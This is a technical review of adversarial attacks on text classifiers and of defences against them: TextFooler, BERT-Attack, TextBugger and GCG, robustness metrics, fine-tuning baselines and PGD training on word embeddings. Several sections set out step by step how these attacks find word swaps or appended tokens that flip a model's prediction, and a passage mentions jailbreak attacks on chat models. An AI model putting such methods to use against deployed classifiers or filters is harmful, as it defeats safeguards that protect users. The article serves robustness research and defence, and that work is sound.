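# Adversarial training baselines for text models: plain fine-tuning, projected gradient descent, embedding perturbation and flooding

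## Attacks on text models and how robustness is measured

A text classifier sorts written input into categories, such as positive or negative film reviews, or toxic or acceptable comments. Small edits can fool most classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model misclassifies it, although a human would still read it correctly. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "Perfect" was changed to "Spotless".

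Researchers have proposed many defences, and most papers compare a new one with the same few training methods. Plain fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a task's ordinary examples, with no defence added. Adversarial training uses inputs altered to raise the model's loss, so that the model learns to handle them. Flooding stops the training loss from falling to zero. To compare these methods, a researcher needs an attack and a way of counting its successes, and both involve more choices than published results tables suggest.

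### From text to probabilities

A classifier splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it, in a table. Most of this research attacks BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018. In its base version, each embedding has 768 numbers. Twelve layers then mix information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. A last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2 for positive and 0 for negative become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

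The training loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. For the review above, the loss is 0.13 if the review is positive and 2.13 if it is negative. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in the model. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number grew a little. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope, using a small batch of examples each time. Stanford's lecture slides *Logistic Regression* list the same parts for a far simpler classifier: features, a function that yields probabilities, a loss and a procedure for lowering it.

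The gradient of the loss can also be computed with respect to the input embeddings while the weights are held fixed. It gives the direction to move each word's vector to make the model more wrong. Adversarial training on embeddings uses these gradients.

### Why small changes are hard to define in text

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too slight for anyone to notice. The largest shift measures how small the change is. Text has no comparable measure. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) points out that readers usually notice even a small edit to a text, and that replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Embeddings are continuous, so they can be shifted by tiny amounts, but the resulting point generally doesn't correspond to any word.

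So attacks on text need a different rule for which changes are allowed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), from much the same group as *TextAttack*, sorts the possible rules into four kinds: the edit must keep the meaning, keep the grammar, change few characters, or arouse no suspicion in a reader. Which of these matter depends on the attacker. Good grammar is necessary for slipping a plagiarised essay past a checker, but someone trying to get an insult past a filter may not care about it.

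### How a word-substitution attack works

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is the attack that papers on defence report most often. It is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the model's weights or training data and can only submit text and see the predicted label and its confidence. The attack starts with a text that the model classifies correctly.

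1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops. The drop is that word's importance. If the deletion alone flips the label, the gain in confidence for the new label counts as well.
2. Sort the words by importance and discard stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. Take the most important word and collect up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors that other researchers had tuned to pull synonyms together. Keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the same part of speech.
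4. Put each candidate into the sentence. Drop it if a separate sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, finds the new sentence too far from the old one. Query the model with the rest.
5. If any candidate flips the label, choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

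In one film review, the attack flipped the label by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Over 1,000 short reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries per text. Most of that drop depends on the ranking in the first step. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random and changed the same share of them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

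*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this two-stage plan but changes where the substitutes come from. It measures a word's importance by masking the word instead of deleting it. It then feeds the whole sentence to a second copy of BERT that has not been fine-tuned, and takes that model's most probable words at each position as candidates. A single pass therefore supplies all the candidates, and they fit the context. The word to be replaced stays visible during this pass, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For sentiment tasks, the method also has to filter out antonyms, which BERT readily proposes. On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack reduced the target's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, using 273 queries. TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% by changing 12.8% of the words, using 743 queries.

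For each important word, TextBugger tries five "bugs": inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character such as a zero for an "o", and replacing the word with a near neighbour in a set of word vectors. It keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. Misspellings work because a model with a fixed dictionary maps every word outside it to one shared "unknown" embedding, so the embedding of "folish" contains no information about "foolish". BERT breaks unfamiliar words into pieces instead, which reduces the effect without removing it. The black-box version of the attack finds the important sentences first and then the important words within them, while the white-box version has access to the weights and computes importance from the gradient.

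All three searches are greedy. They settle one word before trying the next, so they can miss a combination that would have worked. Morris and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm under TextFooler's constraints and raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0%, though with over 40 times as many queries. A model's accuracy against TextFooler is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best attack under the same constraints.

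### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

In Jin and colleagues' tests of TextFooler, human judges gave altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time and scored their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues objected that people call two sentences similar when they merely share most of their words. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the edits preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Across the two attacks they studied, 38% of the edits introduced a grammatical error. One review praised a director for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that switches from positive to negative after that edit is arguably correct.

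When the similarity thresholds in TextFooler were tightened until judges agreed that the meaning survived, and a grammar checker was added, its success rate against BERT on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used substitution methods all produce a large fraction of words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that people could write a substantial number of valid attacks by hand. But an accuracy of 11% under TextFooler does not mean that 89% of reviews have a natural paraphrase that breaks the model.

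Standard attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack are still used. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests against both, and rightly cautions that a high similarity score does not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still malicious.

### Four numbers

Papers on defence usually report the four metrics that Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set out in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences against word substitution.

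- Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs still classified correctly after an attacker has tried to alter them.
- Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attacker flips. (For chat models the same phrase means something else, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.)
- Number of queries is how often, on average, the attacker has to consult the model for each text. A higher number suggests a harder target, but long texts need more queries too, so it only compares models on the same data.

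Accuracy under attack and attack success rate carry nearly the same information. The attacker skips inputs that the model already gets wrong, and these count as errors in accuracy under attack. With clean accuracy *C* and accuracy under attack *A*, the success rate is therefore (*C* − *A*)/*C*, or 1 − *A*/*C*. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes an attack on 200 texts. The model classified 157 of them correctly before the attack and 29 under attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore 29/200, or 14.5%, and the success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%.

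The same conversion works on published tables. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that a plain BERT has 92.7% clean accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 10.8% under TextFooler. The formula gives 1 − 10.8/92.7, or 88.35%, which matches the 88.4% in the paper's table to within rounding. The table is correct, but the paper's text wrongly describes the denominator as all the texts involved, which would give 92.7 − 10.8, or 81.9%. Some tools avoid this confusion by using separate names. The *Glossary* for HEART, a robustness-testing library, uses "robust accuracy" for the score over all samples and "adversarial accuracy" for the score over those that the model first got right.

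Small mismatches between the reported attack success rate and the one calculated from the two accuracies come from sampling. Because attacks are slow, Li, Xu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but the other metrics on 1,000 random samples from it. Their plain BERT on AG News, a set of news items in four topics, has 94.5% clean accuracy and 19.1% accuracy under attack. Those figures should give a success rate of 79.8%, but they report 79.6%.

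Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank models differently. In the *Flooding-X* results on IMDB, a set of long film reviews, one defended model kept 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler and another kept 40.5%, while the attack's success rates were 58.4% and 58.5%. The second model did better on accuracy but slightly worse on success rate because it started from a higher clean accuracy and lost a slightly larger share of it.

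### The objective of adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training loop. In words: find the weights that make the average loss as small as possible when, for every example, an adversary has first applied the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. Li, Xu and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

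Here θ is the model's weights, *x* is a text drawn from the data *D*, *y* is its correct label and *X* is the embeddings of its tokens. The adversary adds the perturbation δ to those embeddings, and the perturbation radius ε limits its size. *L* is the loss and *f* is the classifier. When ε is zero, the inner maximum disappears and the objective becomes that of plain fine-tuning.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by taking a few steps along the gradient and moving the result back inside the limit. The adversary in this formula shifts every embedding at once by a small amount, while TextFooler, the adversary in the tests, swaps only a few whole words. Whether training against the first makes a model more robust to the second has to be tested experimentally.

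### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a known method that a researcher trains and attacks alongside a new one, so that the difference between their scores reflects only the new idea. Scores copied from another paper cannot isolate that effect, as the results for plain BERT show. Each figure below is BERT's accuracy under attack, in percent, with no defence.

| Dataset and attack | Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) | Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) | Liu and colleagues (2022) |
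|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 13.6 | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 11.4 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 12.5 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 10.6 | 27.2 | 6.5 |

A defence that scored 20% against BERT-Attack on AG News would look like a threefold improvement compared with the last column, but a failure compared with the middle one.

Attack settings explain part of the spread. Li, Xu and colleagues objected that earlier papers let attackers change different shares of the words, use different synonym lists and make different numbers of queries. They fixed these settings: at most 50 synonyms per word, at most 30% of words changed on AG News and 10% on IMDB, a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84, and a cap on queries of 50 times the text's length. Their IMDB scores are still the lowest in the table despite the tight limit on changed words, so differences in how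 the models were trained or in the sample of texts must also contribute.

A fair comparison uses the same attack and underlying model for every defence, and no defence uses the attack's synonym list. SAFER, a defence that averages predictions over randomly reworded copies of the input, kept 46.6% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News when it used the attack's list and 31.8% when it did not.

Training settings also need to be controlled. More search steps per example make the inner adversary stronger but take more compute, so Liu and colleagues gave every adversarial method five steps. They also trained every model for ten epochs (passes through the data) and compared the models from the last epoch. The stopping point matters because robustness changes during training. Accuracy under attack for their own method climbed steeply from the seventh epoch, so a comparison at the fifth would have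 given different results.

Even then, small gaps may be due to chance. On QNLI, a task of matching questions to sentences that answer them, the same paper reports 28.1% for PGD and 27.9% for its own method under TextFooler, based on 800 attacked texts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from sampling alone.

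## Plain fine-tuning as the reference point

Most tables of defences start with a row for plain fine-tuning, including recent ones such as those in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025). The score in that row and every gain measured against it depend on more than the attack settings.

### What fine-tuning minimises

Let *F*, with weights θ, be the pretrained network, which turns a text *x* into a vector of features, and let *q*, with weights φ, be the output layer that turns those features into class probabilities. Given *n* labelled texts, plain fine-tuning looks for

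$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log q_\phi\big(y_i \mid F_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Plain fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy averaged over only the training texts. A reworded version of a text affects the loss only if it is also in the training data. Two models can therefore have the same loss and agree on every training review but disagree on most paraphrases, and the loss does not favour the model that is more stable under rewording.

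The loss also falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct class, whatever the source of that confidence. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, and a model can do this by relying more heavily on single words. If "perfect" appears almost only in positive reviews, responding strongly to it lowers the loss, while the model learns little about a rarer synonym such as "spotless".

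Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, add a second term to the plain fine-tuning objective. The term measures how much the prediction changes between a text and the worst rewording the adversary can find. A coefficient β sets its weight, and β = 0 leaves only the plain objective. On IMDB, under the Genetic synonym attack, plain BERT had 38.1% accuracy and BERT trained with the extra term had 74.8%. Under PWWS, another synonym attack, the figures were 40.7% and 68.3%.

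Plain fine-tuning also has no term that keeps the model close to its pretrained weights. Dong and colleagues argue that the model therefore forgets general linguistic features that would have made it more robust. How much this matters seems to depend on the architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks and four datasets. Robustness fell in all eight pairs with BERT's architecture, by 16.84% on average, but rose in the two pairs built on ELECTRA.

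### One name for many models

The choice of pretrained model alone considerably changes how robust the plain fine-tuning baseline is. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, fine-tuned three models on AG News without any defence and attacked them with TextFooler. RoBERTa, a more heavily pretrained relative of BERT, kept 42.9% accuracy, BERT kept 37.5% and GPT-2 kept 27.6%. A more robust baseline does not guarantee a more robust model after adversarial training. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, plain RoBERTa was more robust than plain BERT, but after adversarial training BERT reached 74.8% accuracy under the Genetic attack and RoBERTa 70.3%.

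Papers also differ in how long they run plain fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained for ten epochs, while Raman and colleagues allowed up to twenty. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) reports that training BERT for twenty epochs beyond the usual five left its clean performance roughly unchanged on a small paraphrase dataset. Robustness may still change over those epochs, so clean accuracy cannot determine how long to train, and two equally accurate baselines can differ under attack.

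Raman and colleagues tested the plain model at the epoch with the best clean accuracy on validation data, but chose the epoch for each adversarially trained baseline by accuracy under attack. The plain model may therefore not have been tested at its most robust epoch, so the published gap probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training somewhat.

### Classifying through a prompt

How the classifier is attached also matters, and Raman and colleagues study this choice. The standard method adds a new output layer, or head, to the network. RoBERTa's head has a 768 × 768 weight matrix followed by a smaller matrix with a set of weights for each class, and both start as random numbers. Model-tuning Via Prompts (MVP) drops the head and reuses the gap-filling task from RoBERTa's pretraining.

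1. Attach a template with a blank to the text, such as "This movie is ___".
2. Let the model score the words that could fill the blank, and look only at the candidate answers for each class, such as "great" for a positive review. If a class has several candidates, use the highest score.
3. Do this for four templates, average the scores for each class and predict the class with the highest average.

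Fine-tuning then adjusts all the model's weights on the full training set, without any adversarial examples. Raman and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on five datasets, with three random seeds and 1,000 test texts for each. Their four attacks were TextFooler, the word-substitution part of TextBugger, BERT-Attack and one that introduces misspellings. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent. "Adversarial" means training with a single gradient step on the embeddings, and FreeLB++ is a more elaborate method of the same kind.

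| Dataset | Plain, standard head | Adversarial, standard head | FreeLB++ | MVP | MVP, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 42.9 | 47.7 | 46.9 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 40.2 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 28.2 | 39.0 | 37.2 | 42.9 | 52.2 |
| DBPedia14 (14 topics) | 43.8 | 56.1 | – | 57.2 | 82.7 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 41.5 | 42.1 | – | 44.8 | 46.6 |

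Over the first three datasets and all four attacks, MVP's accuracy under attack averaged 8 points above the plain model's and 3.5 above that of the adversarially trained defences. Its clean accuracy was never more than 0.3 points below the plain model's, and on BoolQ it was 1.4 points higher. But on AG News with GPT-2, MVP's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.4%, compared with 39.6% for adversarial training with a standard head.

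Plain BERT scored 78.1% on AG News under BERT-Attack in this study, far above its scores in earlier papers. Raman and colleagues limited the attack to 100 queries per text because it is slow, and this limit probably explains much of the difference.

### Why prompts help without adversarial examples

Raman and colleagues attribute the gain to two causes. The first is that the standard head starts with random weights. For a linear head with weight matrix *W*, the gradient that reaches the features is *W*ᵀ(*p* − *y*), where *p* is the predicted probabilities and *y* is the correct answer written as ones and zeros. While *W* is still random, this gradient pushes the pretrained features in arbitrary directions and overwrites some of what the model learned in pretraining before the head has learned anything.

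Several experiments support this. Deleting the random 768 × 768 matrix and keeping only the small final layer raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on BoolQ from 28.2% to 37.4%. Fitting the small layer first, with the network frozen, and then fine-tuning everything gave 37.5%. Adding the matrix back to this second set-up lowered accuracy to 33.9%. The pattern on AG News was the same, with smaller differences.

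The other proposed cause is that filling in blanks matches the pretraining task. When Raman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a RoBERTa network without pretraining, MVP's advantage disappeared. Its accuracy under attack on BoolQ was 11.7%, against 14.8% for the standard head. The meaning of the prompt hardly matters. MVP still had 42.1% accuracy under attack with "jack" and "john" as the answers instead of "true" and "false", and the template "Ruby emerald ___" did about as well as sensible templates.

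It is less clear how much the matching task adds, because MVP also averages over four templates. With a single template, it kept 35.9% on BoolQ, less than adversarial training achieved with the standard head and slightly less than the standard head without its random matrix. So nearly half of MVP's 14.7-point gain on BoolQ comes from averaging, which makes predictions about 1.45 times slower. On AG News, MVP kept 48.6% with one template, against 46.7% for the standard head without its random matrix, so the prompt itself does seem to help a little there.

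Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attacks make the texts harder even for people. Raman and colleagues showed graduate students BoolQ texts that TextFooler had altered and the adversarially trained MVP model had misclassified. The students answered 74% of them correctly, compared with 85% of unaltered texts.

### Updating only some of the weights

*ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) keeps the standard head but updates only some of the weights at each training step. It gives every weight a risk score, updates the lowest-scoring share and freezes the rest. That share is a setting between 10% and 90%.

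ROSE proposes two scores for weights. For the first-order score, the network processes each text twice with different dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to produce two slightly different predictions. A weight's score is the size of the gradient of the divergence between these predictions with respect to that weight. A high score means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect how much the predictions disagree. ROSE uses this gradient only to choose weights, then updates those weights using the ordinary loss.

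The second-order score compares a weight's current gradient *g* with *m*, the running average of past gradients that the optimiser already keeps:

$$r = \left|\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\|g\|}{\|m\|} - 1\right|$$

Here β₁ controls how slowly the average changes. Jiang and colleagues want to hold back aggressive updates that fit the quirks of a few examples. The formula matches that aim only loosely, because with the usual β₁ of 0.9 the score is lowest when the current gradient is ten times the average. An ensemble version averages the two selections, so each weight takes a full step, half a step or none.

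The tests used AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarial examples generated with 14 attack methods and checked by human annotators. Averaged over four tasks, plain RoBERTa-base scored 24.8%, FreeLB (the predecessor of FreeLB++) scored 37.1% and the ROSE ensemble scored 41.1%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points on any task. Child-Tuning, which freezes all but the weights it rates most informative for the task, scored 22.6%, below plain fine-tuning, so freezing weights is not enough by itself to improve robustness.

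These results are weaker evidence than a direct attack would give, because nobody searched for examples that fool the ROSE models specifically. The ensemble's performance also depends on how it weights its two selections. Equal weighting gave RoBERTa-base an average of 65.0% over clean and adversarial data. The four other weightings that Jiang and colleagues tried gave between 58.4% and 61.1%, all below FreeLB's 63.3%.

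Using a larger pretrained model improved robustness more than any of these methods. RoBERTa-large with plain fine-tuning scored 55.4% on the same adversarial examples, 14 points above RoBERTa-base with the ROSE ensemble.

### Does size make a plain model robust?

Two sizes of one model can't establish a trend. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), Howe, Zajac and colleagues at FAR AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, tested ten models from Pythia, a family of language models that share the same pretraining data and procedure. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each one for a single epoch on tasks that included spam detection and IMDB, then attacked it with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds ten tokens to the end of a text. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens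 and keeps the best. The added tokens are usually gibberish, so the correct label stays the same.

Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak and noisy, and the median over three seeds did not improve steadily with size. To find out why, the team varied the randomly initialized head and started from different checkpoints in the last tenth of pretraining. These changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size did, and the checkpoint had a larger effect than the head. Two baselines with the same name, size and clean accuracy can therefore differ in robustness because they started from different pretraining checkpoints.

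In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the later version of the study, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained for three epochs and added tasks, attacks and the newer Qwen2.5 models. On IMDB, GCG's median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, however, the rate was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, except for its chat versions, which had already had safety training and became steadily more robust with size.

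Later work has not produced a simpler rule. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that TextFooler succeeded more often against smaller versions of BERT-like models and GPT-2. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter reward models, which score the quality of chatbot answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better on larger models.

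*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much an attacker gains per unit of computing. This gain was 19.7 times smaller on the largest of three Qwen2.5 chat models (7 billion parameters) than on the smallest (0.5 billion) for the GCG attack, but only 2.6 times smaller for the JailBroken attack. Some of the drop comes from model size alone, because running a model 14 times as large takes roughly 14 times as much computing.

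### What a defence has to beat

In Raman and colleagues' results, removing one layer, the random matrix in plain RoBERTa's head, improved robustness to TextFooler about as much as FreeLB++ did, although FreeLB++ takes ten search steps for every batch. Plain RoBERTa without the matrix kept 37.4% on BoolQ and 46.7% on AG News, while FreeLB++ kept 37.2% and 46.9%. The two gains might add up if the changes were combined, but comparing FreeLB++ only with the standard head cannot show whether they do.

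A defence needs to beat the best plain model from the same pretrained weights, with a head that adds few randomly initialised weights. Both models should train until they converge, and the epoch to test should be chosen by the same rule for both. The gain must also exceed the variation between runs. Plain BERT's accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler was 21.8%, with a spread of 4.4 points over three seeds, so a single run at 25% would be weak evidence that a defence works.

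Some plausible defences do not significantly improve on plain fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of 9,595 film-review sentences, fine-tuned BERT on the result and found no significant change in robustness over five seeds. Howe and colleagues had much more success by repeatedly attacking their classifiers and training them on the results. GCG's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. In their earlier study, a small model trained this way was more robust than a large one fine-tuned only on clean data.

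## Projected gradient descent on word embeddings

Attacking real text during training is slow because each text takes many queries and the adversarial examples soon go out of date as the weights change after every batch. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids the search over words by perturbing their embeddings. It needs no synonym list, so the defender does not have to guess which list an attacker will use.

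### The algorithm

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes PGD for word embeddings. A text of *n* tokens, with *d* numbers per embedding, forms an *n* × *d* matrix *X*. The perturbation δ has the same shape.

1. Random start: fill δ with small random numbers. A common choice draws each one uniformly between −ε₀ and ε₀ and divides it by √(*nd*), so that the length of δ stays near 0.58ε₀ however long the text is.
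2. Gradient: run the model on *X* + δ, compute the loss for the correct label and work backwards through the network to find *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The weights do not change.
3. Step: add α*g*/‖*g*‖ to δ, where α is the step size. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same length, so a text that the model classifies confidently, with a tiny gradient, still moves.
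4. Projection: if δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken *K* steps.
6. Weight update: run the model on *X* + δ, treat δ as a constant and move the weights against the gradient of the loss.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

where Π stands for the projection. The search climbs the loss, but the name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

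Some versions use the sign of each number in *g* instead of the normalised gradient. Every number then moves by the same amount, and ε limits the largest single change instead of the overall length. The limit can also apply to the length of δ over the whole text, as in Zhu and colleagues' work, or to each token separately. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which runs ten-step PGD on GPT-2, limits each token's perturbation to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Values of ε from two papers are therefore comparable only if both measure the perturbation in the same way.

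The last step needs justification because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, justify it with Danskin's theorem. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst point, but in their experiments the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

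### A worked example

For example, suppose a logistic classifier has two inputs and weights *w* = (2, −1). The input is (1, 0.5) and its correct label is +1. The margin, which is the label times the weighted sum, is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The loss is ln(1 + *e*^(−margin)), or 0.20. The radius is 0.5, the step size is 0.3, and δ starts at (0, 0) to keep the arithmetic simple.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.18 × (2, −1), or (−0.36, 0.18). Dividing by its length gives (−0.89, 0.45), and PGD moves the input 0.3 in that direction.

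| | δ | Length of δ | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| After the first step | (−0.27, 0.13) | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Second step, before projection | (−0.54, 0.27) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Second step, after projection | (−0.45, 0.22) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

A third step would go past the radius and be projected back to the same point. The classifier still gets the input right because the decision boundary is 0.67 away.

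The weight update now uses the perturbed input, (0.55, 0.72), which moves the weights in the direction (0.22, 0.29) instead of the (0.18, 0.09) that the original input would have given. The second weight, −1, therefore shrinks towards zero about three times as fast, while the first grows only slightly faster. As a result, the classifier depends less on the second coordinate, which the adversary can exploit.

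A single step of 0.5 would have reached the same point, because the gradient of a linear classifier always points in the same direction. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes along the path, and a search with several steps can adjust to these changes.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the earliest fast attack on images, takes one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, to the edge of the permitted region. This step maximizes the loss if the loss is linear inside that region.

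In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied the idea to text. They took one normalised step on the word embeddings of a recurrent network, which reads words in order, and added the loss on the perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss. Because a model can make a perturbation of fixed size negligible by learning very large embeddings, they also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

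On IMDB, this training cut the error rate on unaltered reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise cut it only to 7.20%. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so noise hardly changes the loss. Miyato and colleagues presented the method purely as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and did not attack their models with altered text.

Mądry and colleagues, working on images, made the multi-step search the standard form of adversarial training. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find points with much higher loss. Training with FGSM at a large radius gave no robustness to PGD, because the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. At a small radius, the loss was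 often close enough to linear for FGSM to work about as well as PGD. They trained with 40 PGD steps for handwritten digits and 7 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

Other researchers later got single-step training to work on images, though not reliably. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training data. A random start helps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. But in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

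### How many steps, and how far?

Taking more steps can improve the search for a perturbation δ, or it can simply let δ grow larger. Each normalised step has length α, so after *t* steps δ can't be much longer than *t*α. If *t*α is below ε, the projection has no effect, and the number of steps determines the actual radius of the search.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested both settings on AG News. They varied the radius used to train BERT with PGD while keeping the step settings fixed.

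| Radius ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| No projection | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |

Increasing the radius doubled accuracy under TextFooler without reducing clean accuracy. Earlier work often used a radius of about 0.01, so its weak results are partly due to too small a radius. The last two rows are identical because the search never reaches a radius of 1.

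Li, Xu and colleagues then removed the projection and varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack at 10, and both fell with further steps. They suggest that too few steps explore too little of the space around each text, while too many produce inputs so unlike the originals that training on them harms the model. Because the step size stayed fixed, adding steps also enlarged the region the search could reach, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of a larger region from that of a more careful search.

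Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, come closer to separating the two by setting the step size to ε/*K*, so that the search can cover the same total distance whatever the number of steps. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open chat model, on six tasks in turn. Extra steps did not improve average performance on unaltered inputs, which was 55.9 with one step, 55.8 with three and 55.9 with ten, compared with 55.2 without perturbations and 55.1 with random noise. With ten steps, the model forgot more of its earlier tasks. The comparison did not measure how the number of steps affects robustness.

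### Points that match no word

A vocabulary covers very little of the embedding space. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how far each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a miniature version of BERT, is from its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. Straight-line distances are at least as large.

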